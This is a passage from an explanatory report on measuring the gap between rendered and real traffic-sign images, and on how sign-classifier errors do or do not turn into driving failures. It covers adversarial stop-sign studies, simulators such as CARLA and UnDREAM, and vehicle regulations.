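Alcorn and colleagues also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, an umbrella and a street sign from unusual angles. The network recognised all four in their usual poses but misclassified them in some unusual ones. Viewpoint failures therefore happen with a real street sign, but the researchers extracted only misclassified frames, so there is no failure rate to compare with the rate for renders.

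In one of their training experiments, improvements on rendered objects mostly failed to carry over to other objects. They trained AlexNet on renders of the 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. Its median error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from classes it had seen, the rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

### How to measure the gap for signs

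These experiments used older networks, so their percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform. A team could still combine their methods to measure the sim-to-real gap for a set of signs. It would photograph real signs from measured camera positions, record the surrounding light with a panoramic photograph, and render the same scenes. It should choose the conditions before seeing any results, so that it doesn't favour scenes where the results on photographs and renderings agree.

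Each pair of images has one of four outcomes. If the classifier is wrong only on the render, the failure is a false alarm. If it is wrong only on the photograph, the render has missed a failure. Two rates summarise these errors:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{wrong only on render}}{\text{all wrong on render}} \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{wrong only on photograph}}{\text{all wrong on photograph}}$$

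In an invented example, the team tests stop signs at three distances and two viewing angles, with 20 pairs in each condition.

| Distance | Angle | Both right | False alarm | Missed failure | Both wrong | Accuracy on renders | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5° | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 m | 30° | 14 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 70% | 90% |
| 20 m | 5° | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
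| 20 m | 30° | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 65% | 80% |
| 40 m | 5° | 14 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 40 m | 30° | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 65% | 60% |
| All | All | 88 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Only 10 of the 21 failures on renders also occur on the matching photographs, and another 11 failures occur only on photographs. Despite these mismatches, overall accuracy is the same on both. The results agree on 82% of pairs, but this is weak evidence that renders predict real failures, because two unrelated sets of results with this accuracy would agree on 71%.

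All the false alarms occur at 30 degrees, so the renderer may produce too much glare there. Most missed failures occur at 40 metres, where a real camera adds blur and noise to a sign that covers few pixels. The team could add blur and noise to the renders and see whether the missed failures then appear in them.

An overall comparison with real data can hide a gap. AdvScene closely matched real photographs overall, but it had errors beyond 3 metres.

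Twenty pairs per condition are too few for firm conclusions. At 40 metres and 5 degrees, all five disagreements are missed failures, but even if false alarms and missed failures were equally likely, five disagreements would all be of the same type in one test out of 16. The team should also photograph each scene twice. If two photographs of the same scene agree only 90% of the time, because of noise or a slight movement of the camera, no renderer can be expected to agree with a photograph much more often than that.

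Failures found by a search need a separate check. A search may find an error that occurs only within a fraction of a degree, and nobody can place a camera that precisely by hand, so one correctly classified photograph would be weak evidence that the failure occurs only in renders. A better test is to take perhaps 20 photographs within a degree or two of the angle the search found and compare their failure rate with that of 20 renders from the same range.

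To measure ranking transfer, the team would test several classifiers on both sets of images and compute a rank correlation. For *m* classifiers, with *d*ᵢ the difference between classifier *i*'s two ranks, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Suppose five classifiers rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on renders and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on photographs. Four of them move by one place, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A random order would give a correlation at least this high about once in 15 attempts, so the test needs more classifiers. They should preferably have similar ordinary accuracy. Otherwise, the correlation may only reflect that better classifiers do better on both kinds of image, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed from their comparison.

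The team should also calculate the correlation for each condition, because it can vary as much as it did between snow and night in the comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues.

### Rendering errors and missing causes

Critics of simple renders argue that some failures come from the rendering itself. The Signset experiments support this, because changing only the renderer increased a network's errors. Rendering errors are also a much bigger problem for worst-case than average-case accuracy.

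A renderer can be accurate enough to estimate a classifier's average accuracy and still be useless for finding its worst case. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on photographs, but rendering errors mislead it on 1% of the allowed settings in each scene. Its average-case accuracy on renders is 99%, close to the true 100%. A random search that tries 225 settings per scene finds at least one of these errors in about 90% of scenes (1 − 0.99²²⁵), so the measured worst-case accuracy is about 10%, although the true figure for photographs is 100%.

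False failures also make up a larger share of rendered failures as classifiers improve. If a renderer reproduces every real failure and adds false ones on 1% of images, the false ones are about 5% of all failures for a classifier that is wrong on 20% of photographs, and half for a classifier that is wrong on 1%. Rendered and real failures agreed well for ResNet-18 in 2021, but the agreement may therefore be worse for a stronger network.

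More realistic rendering reduces these errors, but it doesn't help if the scene lacks the cause of a real failure. For example, the network recognised many of the renders matching the typical-looking photographs collected by Alcorn and colleagues, even though those renders had real backgrounds. The simple renderer in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* was useful for training because it included the change in light on the orange that mattered in the test.

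How realistic a render must be depends on what the test varies. Changes in camera angle mainly require the correct outline and perspective, which are easy to get right for a flat sign. Changes in light also require an accurate model of the surface. Failures caused by camera angle in the 2023 benchmark are therefore more likely to occur in real images than those caused by glare, though only photographs can confirm this.

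### No matched photographs for the 2023 benchmark

Venkatesh and colleagues report no tests on real photographs, and nobody else appears to have made a matching set of photographs for their benchmark. It is therefore unknown whether adversarial training on its renders helps with real signs, whether the same failures occur in photographs, or whether the training methods would rank in the same order on them. The last question matters most because the benchmark's main purpose is to compare methods.

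A first test could be fairly small. The benchmark's camera is only 20 to 30 centimetres from the sign, so a team could print the 56 signs on card and photograph them on a table against a plain background. The team could reproduce many of the benchmark's settings with a lamp of adjustable colour and a measured camera mount. Forty settings per sign would give 2,240 photographs, which would take about 75 hours at two minutes each. The team could then test the seven classifiers from the training comparison on both the photographs and the matching renders.

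This test would measure average-case accuracy and whether the classifiers' ranking on rendered images holds on real ones. To measure worst-case accuracy, the team would also have to recreate a sample of the failures found by the searches and take several photographs around each one. Venkatesh and colleagues could run the test most easily, because others would first have to rebuild the scenes and retrain the classifiers.

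## What sign-recognition robustness says about driving

A wrong label would not necessarily cause a driving mistake, even if every failure on a rendered sign also occurred on the matching photograph. A car captures many images of the same sign, it may have a map that contains the speed limit, and its planning software controls when it brakes. Each of these can correct a classifier's error or make it worse.

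### From a sign to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign, a detector first marks the parts of the street image that may contain a sign. If it misses the stop sign, the classifier never receives that part of the image, so its accuracy makes no difference. If the detector marks a red advertisement, the classifier can correct the mistake only if "not a sign" is one of its possible answers. The classifiers in the 2023 traffic-sign benchmark must choose one of 56 signs, so they would label the advertisement as a road sign.

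Accuracy weights all of a classifier's errors equally, but their effects on driving differ. A car that reads a stop sign as a yield sign will probably still slow down, whereas a car that reads a speed limit of 30 as 80 may accelerate.

Next, a tracker links the detections of one sign across frames. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the sign should appear next and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. With tracking, the system can use other frames to override a single wrong label or fill in a frame where the detector missed the sign. But a tracker can also confuse two signs. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) simulates cars that treat detections within 2 metres in successive frames as possible matches and average their positions. Two signs on one pole are closer than that, so distance alone can't separate them.

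A map can supply the speed limit when the camera fails, and the camera can read a new limit that the map lacks. Early systems combined the two according to how reliable each source was. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) points out that combining them can't help when both give the same wrong limit, which can happen as a car leaves a main road.

Some maps are built from the cameras of many cars, and their accuracy depends on whether the cars make the same errors. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* simulates this by giving each detected sign the correct type with a fixed probability and otherwise another type at random. With random errors like these, more cars make the map more accurate. But a sticker that turns a 3 into an 8 would mislead most cars in the same way, so more cars would only add support for the wrong speed limit.

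Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that a plate is beside the road because retroreflective signs return a strong signal. It is much less useful for reading what is printed on it, so it helps more with detection errors than with wrong labels.

Finally, the planner decides whether to brake and how hard. It can slow down when the label is uncertain, but if it acts on every label, a single false "stop" can cause hard braking on an open road. The planner also needs the correct label before the braking point, because recognising a stop sign after that is no better than missing it.

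### Twenty images of one sign

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes just over two seconds to get from 40 metres to 10 metres away from a sign. Suppose it classifies the sign 20 times on the way and takes a majority vote, and that the classifier is right on 95% of images.

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least half of the 20 labels are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{20-k} \approx 1.1\times 10^{-8}$$

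The vote would fail on about one sign in 90 million.

Now suppose the errors mostly share a cause, low sun. The sun is low in 5% of approaches, and the classifier mislabels 90% of the images in those approaches and 0.5% in all others. Accuracy per image is still about 95%, but the vote fails on nearly every sign approached in low sun, which is about one sign in 20 overall.

| How the system uses the 20 labels | It fails if | Signs that fail, independent errors | Signs that fail, shared cause |
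|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first correct label | All 20 are wrong | Practically none | 0.6% |
| Takes a majority vote | At least 10 are wrong | 0.000001% | 5% |
| Reacts to every label | Any label is wrong | 64% | 14% |

The last row shows that a shared cause isn't always worse. If a single wrong label is enough to make the car brake, errors concentrated in a few approaches affect fewer signs than errors spread over all of them.

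For a majority vote, the failure rate per sign depends on the error rate *e* in each condition *c*, and on how often that condition occurs:

$$\Pr(\text{sign fails}) = \sum_c \Pr(c)\,\Pr\big[\text{at least 10 of 20 wrong} \mid e_c\big]$$

Accuracy per image gives only the average of the *e* values, and very different sets of values can have the same average.

Measurements on signs look more like the shared-cause example. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues took GTSRB's training images in the order the car recorded them and added rain, haze, dirt, a steamed-up lens and five other defects. A network mislabelled 7.89% of the images in series of ten, and the majority vote over all ten images was wrong in 3.69% of series. If the errors were independent, at least half of the labels would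 be wrong in fewer than 0.1% of series.

Groß and colleagues explain that constant or slowly changing conditions cause the same mistake to repeat. Their experiment is partly responsible for this repetition, because they kept most defects the same throughout a series. But this is realistic for dirt on a sign or a low sun, since neither changes much in two seconds.

They also trained a decision tree to estimate how likely the voted label is to be wrong, using the image conditions and the agreement between earlier labels. In 65.9% of cases, it estimated the risk of error at 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. In the remaining cases, where the estimated risk is higher, a planner could rely on the map or slow down. Multiplying the uncertainties of the separate images, as if their errors were independent, gave uncertainty estimates that were far too low.

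The last images of an approach may also come too late for the car to stop in time. A car travelling at about 50 km/h needs roughly 15 metres to brake to a stop. If the 20 images are evenly spaced between 40 and 10 metres from the sign, the last four, which show the sign at its largest, fall within that braking distance.

A worst-case score on rendered signs counts one bad camera angle as a failure, but a moving car passes that angle in a frame or two and can use its other frames to correct the error. A light direction that causes errors from 40 metres to 15 is much more serious. A rendered benchmark could test for this by fixing the sun's position, rendering the whole approach and checking the system's output at the braking point. The 2023 benchmark covers too narrow a range of distances for such a test.

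### Altered stop signs, from classifiers to cars

Researchers have studied the steps between a classifier's error and a car's behavior more closely for deliberately altered stop signs than for ordinary light and camera changes. In 2017, one team made posters and stickers that caused classifiers to mislabel stop signs. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), other researchers ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that team's images and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published images, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as genuine ones.

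The earlier result showed only that attacks on classifiers don't automatically work on detectors, so the word "currently" in the title was warranted. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers designed to fool detectors. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. Faster R-CNN missed it in 40.2% of frames with the poster, even though the researchers had not designed the poster for that detector.

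In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a car fails to stop when its detector misses a stop sign in some frames. They printed full-size altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 metres to 4 metres along the path of a car in its lane, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then used these rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and controls for steering and braking, and ran every attack ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

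The car never ran the stop sign, although one attack had a reported success rate of 71.2% on the YOLO v2 detector alone. The table shows how often YOLO v2 found the sign.

| Distance | Ordinary stop sign | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20 to 25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25 to 45 m | 0% | 0% |

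The 71.2% figure is the share of missed frames averaged over nine distance ranges. The average for the ordinary sign is 66.4%, so most of the attack's apparent success comes from an old detector that can't find any stop sign beyond 25 metres. The alteration added missed frames mainly within 5 metres, where it is too late to brake.

The simulation drops detections at random within each distance range, which treats errors in successive frames as independent. If the real errors came in long runs, the tracker would have more trouble bridging them, and the car might have missed some stops. Playing back the recorded sequence of hits and misses would avoid this problem.

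Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which the car has to decide to brake, which raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks were strongest at the wrong distances, so the first result didn't show that the detectors were safe.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same research group, tested four car models on sale from best-selling US brands with altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the alteration had no effect. In the other two, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers on these attacks.

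Part of the explanation seems to be that many commercial systems store a sign's type and location once they detect it, and keep them until the car has passed. An ordinary tracker typically forgets a sign within three seconds. To hide a sign from a system with this memory, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. To create a false sign, one success is enough. If *q*ᵢ is the chance of success at moment *i*, and the moments are independent, then

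$$\Pr(\text{hide}) = \prod_i q_i \qquad\qquad \Pr(\text{create}) = 1-\prod_i (1-q_i)$$

An attack with a 50% chance of success at each of ten moments hides a real sign 0.1% of the time and creates a false one 99.9% of the time. Natural errors should behave the same way. Remembering detected signs helps when glare hides a sign for half a second, but it prolongs the error when the detector briefly mistakes a billboard for a speed limit sign.

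These tests show that a failure rate measured on a research network can be a poor predictor of how often a car will fail. They provide little evidence about how often commercial systems misread ordinary signs in bad light.

### Sign detection in difficult street video

CURE-TSD is the street-video counterpart of CURE-TSR, which contains cropped signs. Its real part consists of 49 Belgian videos of 300 frames each, plus copies edited with the same 12 effects. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* gives results for the two best detection systems from a 2017 student competition. Precision is the share of reported signs that are correct, and recall is the share of actual signs that the system finds. The table shows the average of the two systems' results for most of the effects.

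| Added effect | Precision | Recall | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.18 | |
| Compression errors | 0.11 | 0.01 | 93% |
| Overexposure | 0.14 | 0.02 | 92% |
| Rain | 0.22 | 0.02 | 87% |
| Haze | 0.44 | 0.04 | 79% |
| Snow | 0.44 | 0.05 | 72% |
| Dirty lens | 0.36 | 0.05 | 71% |
| Darkening | 0.41 | 0.11 | 41% |
| Shadow | 0.46 | 0.15 | 21% |
| Average of all 12 effects | 0.36 | 0.06 | 68% |

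On average, precision fell by 29% and recall by 68%. But the systems missed 82% of signs even in the original videos, so these figures can't represent a modern car's performance.

The two systems behind this average also differed greatly. The first found 29% of signs in the original videos and lost 80% of that recall under the added effects. The second lost only 22%, but it had found just 7% of signs in the original videos. A relative loss can therefore make a poor detector look robust. The results are more useful for diagnosing why a system fails. Removing the colour from the video eliminated the first system's recall but reduced the second's by only 10%, which suggests that the first depended heavily on colour.

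The full dataset adds videos of a virtual city, made with the game engine Unreal Engine 4. In *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*, Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) compared four competition entries on the real and virtual videos. The average rank correlation between real and virtual results was 0.915 for recall and 0.781 for precision. They conclude from this that a simulator can predict robustness in similar real conditions.

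The correlation between results on real and virtual videos is weaker support for simulation than it seems, because Temel and colleagues added the rain, blur and other effects to both sets with the same editing software. It shows that these edits had similar effects on the real and virtual videos, but not that either kind of edited video predicts performance in real rain.

### Testing the classifier or the whole car

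Good evidence supports testing the whole system. A stop-sign attack with a reported success rate of 71% caused no violations in simulation, and most of the attacks on commercial cars had no effect. A system can even drive worse with a classifier that is more accurate on single images. If a classifier is right on 95% of images and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 20 frames is almost never wrong. A classifier that is right on 98% of images, but wrong on every image in the 2% of approaches with low sun, misreads one sign in 50 even with the vote.

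A car can also recognise a sign correctly and still respond to it wrongly. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles in the United States because a "rolling stop" feature in its driver-assistance software let them pass all-way stop signs at low speed without stopping. According to the recall documents, the software did this by design under certain conditions, so no test of a sign classifier could have found the problem.

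The best argument for testing the classifier separately is that later steps mostly correct errors that don't share a cause. Votes, trackers and maps made from camera data can all fail when low sun or damage to a sign repeatedly causes the same error. Berghoff and colleagues found one such cause in lighting. Many of the images on which a classifier failed showed direct sunlight or very low brightness. The classifiers were much less robust when brightness varied across a sign than when it changed evenly. They were also less robust to pairs of changes than to single ones. One classifier was robust to shifting on 94.7% of images and to scaling on 93.0%, but to both together on only 85.5%.

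Tests of the whole system can easily miss a rare cause of failure, and when the system does fail, the team still has to find out which part was responsible. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one sign in 10,000 in a given condition, a team would need about 30,000 approaches in that condition without a failure. Running that many tests on crops is a matter of computing time, and a team can begin before it has a car, a planner or a finished tracker.

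A good result for the whole system can also depend on protections that later disappear. The simulated car stopped at the altered signs until Wang and colleagues made the attack work at the critical distances. A weak classifier may seem harmless as long as the map is up to date.

A test on crops can show that a classifier is weak in low sun and help a developer fix it. Showing that the car will miss stop signs in low sun requires at least a test over whole approaches to the sign, with the tracker and planner running. An ordinary road test may include very little low sun, so passing one is not a good reason to dismiss the classifier's weakness.

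### How researchers test driving perception in 2025 and 2026

Many tests still use fixed images, such as the edited street scenes and real weather photographs that Agnihotri and colleagues compared in 2025. In these open-loop tests, the system's answer doesn't affect the next image. They work well for comparing detectors, but they can't show whether a late detection still leaves time to brake.

In a closed-loop simulator, the system's steering and braking change what the camera records next, so researchers can see a missed sign lead to a missed stop. CARLA, an open simulator of this kind built on Unreal Engine, also lets them change the weather, light, traffic and camera position. Its images have the same problems as other rendered images. If the system misses a sign only because the image is rendered, the planner's response to that failure is also unrealistic.

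Scenes reconstructed from driving recordings reduce the difference in appearance between rendered and real images. AdvScene maps detection failures in 28 reconstructed Waymo streets, but no simulated car reacts to those failures. To include a car that reacts, a simulator has to redraw the street from wherever the car goes, and the images tend to get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path.

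Most photorealistic simulators don't provide gradients, so a search for failures can't follow them back into the scene. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, worked around this by rendering a car in a differentiable renderer and pasting it into a CARLA background, with matching camera and light settings. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *UnDREAM*, connect the two kinds of renderer more closely. Their software works in a loop:

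1. Unreal Engine 5 renders a sequence of images with the chosen street or park, weather, light and camera path.
2. A neural network classifies the images or detects objects in them, and the software calculates the loss.
3. Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer, receives a copy of the scene with the object and camera in the same positions. It calculates how the object's surface pattern, or texture, should change to increase the error.
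4. The software puts the new texture back on the object in Unreal Engine and renders the sequence again.

This solves a problem with earlier attacks, which often stopped working once the simulator applied its own light to the pattern. In the main demonstration, which shows a person walking in a park, the strongest attack reduced a network's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%, and the detection score fell from 100 to 6.9.

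Although UnDREAM is described as a differentiable simulation, its gradients change only the texture. A user can choose the weather, light and camera angle, but has to search over them by other means, such as random search or CMA. Phute and colleagues note that Mitsuba doesn't support complex weather, so the gradient may not fully account for rain or fog in the Unreal images. Their demonstrations include no traffic signs and no driving system that reacts to the network's errors. UnDREAM could still be a good starting point for testing signs, because it can place a sign in a realistic street and render the complete approach to it.

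### Driving systems without a sign classifier

Some newer driving systems use one large network to turn camera images directly into a steering path or a speed. Such a network may respond to signs without producing the label "stop", so there may be no classifier to test. Developers can train it to label signs as an extra task, but a correct label doesn't prove that the driving output depends on the sign.

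A tester can instead measure behaviour by running the same simulated approach twice, changing only the sign, and comparing the car's speeds. If the car passes a 30 km/h sign at 47 km/h and a 50 km/h sign at 48 km/h, it is hardly using the sign, even if its internal representations encode the limit. To test robustness, the tester repeats both runs with a lower sun or a different camera position and checks whether the difference in speed remains.

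Tests with stop signs need extra care because the signs usually stand at junctions, often next to a painted line, and a driving network may be stopping for the line or the crossing traffic instead. Removing only the sign would show whether it is. Rendered signs suit such tests well because a tester can change the sign and nothing else.

Separate sign recognition is still in use, however. Wang and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling US car brands of 2023. A tester can often read the result on these cars' dashboards.

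### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which a manufacturer designs a driving system, including the roads, weather, light and speeds. Robustness tests often lack a reason for choosing one range of scene parameters over another, and the operational design domain provides one.

A shuttle that drives by day on one fixed route, at up to 25 km/h, can recognise a stop sign later than a car at 50 km/h because its braking distance is about a quarter as long. Its manufacturer can measure the camera's angle to every sign on the route and calculate the sun's position for every hour of the year. Tests with green light or a sign tilted by 40 degrees would then be irrelevant, but testing a low sun behind one particular sign might take hundreds of renders.

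Groß and colleagues did something similar for a car driving in Germany. They combined historical weather records with street locations to produce 2.7 million realistic settings, then drew their test conditions from those settings.

The limits of the operating domain need testing too. If a manufacturer excludes heavy snow, the classifier doesn't have to read signs in it, but the system has to detect that it has left its domain. A classifier that gives wrong answers with high confidence in heavy snow could make that detection harder.

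### What rules and consumer tests ask for

European rules mostly apply to what the vehicle does. Since July 2024, the EU's General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) has required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the speed limit and responds when the car exceeds it. Commission Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 sets the technical requirements and lets manufacturers use cameras, maps or both, so a car with a mediocre sign classifier and a good map can meet them. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers, also gives credit for speed assistance. Its protocols have included conditional limits, such as those that apply only in wet weather. A classifier for single signs can't handle these limits unless it also reads the additional plate.

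UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires these systems to follow the traffic rules of the country where they operate, and leaves it to the manufacturer to show how they do so. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to describe the operational design domain. Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence if they can show that the tools are credible. For rendered signs, matched photographs would be a natural part of the evidence of credibility.

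ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It gives developers guidance on setting safety requirements, choosing data and arguing that the system is safe, but it isn't a law and has no pass mark for traffic-sign recognition.

Article 2(2) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

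Berghoff and colleagues called in 2021 for compulsory criteria for testing how well such systems withstand natural changes and attacks. None of these documents appears to set a minimum robustness score for a sign classifier. Such a score would be easy to check, but a manufacturer could meet it even if the classifier's errors were concentrated in low sun. A useful rule would have to set limits for each condition and count errors over a vehicle's whole approach to a sign instead of on single images.
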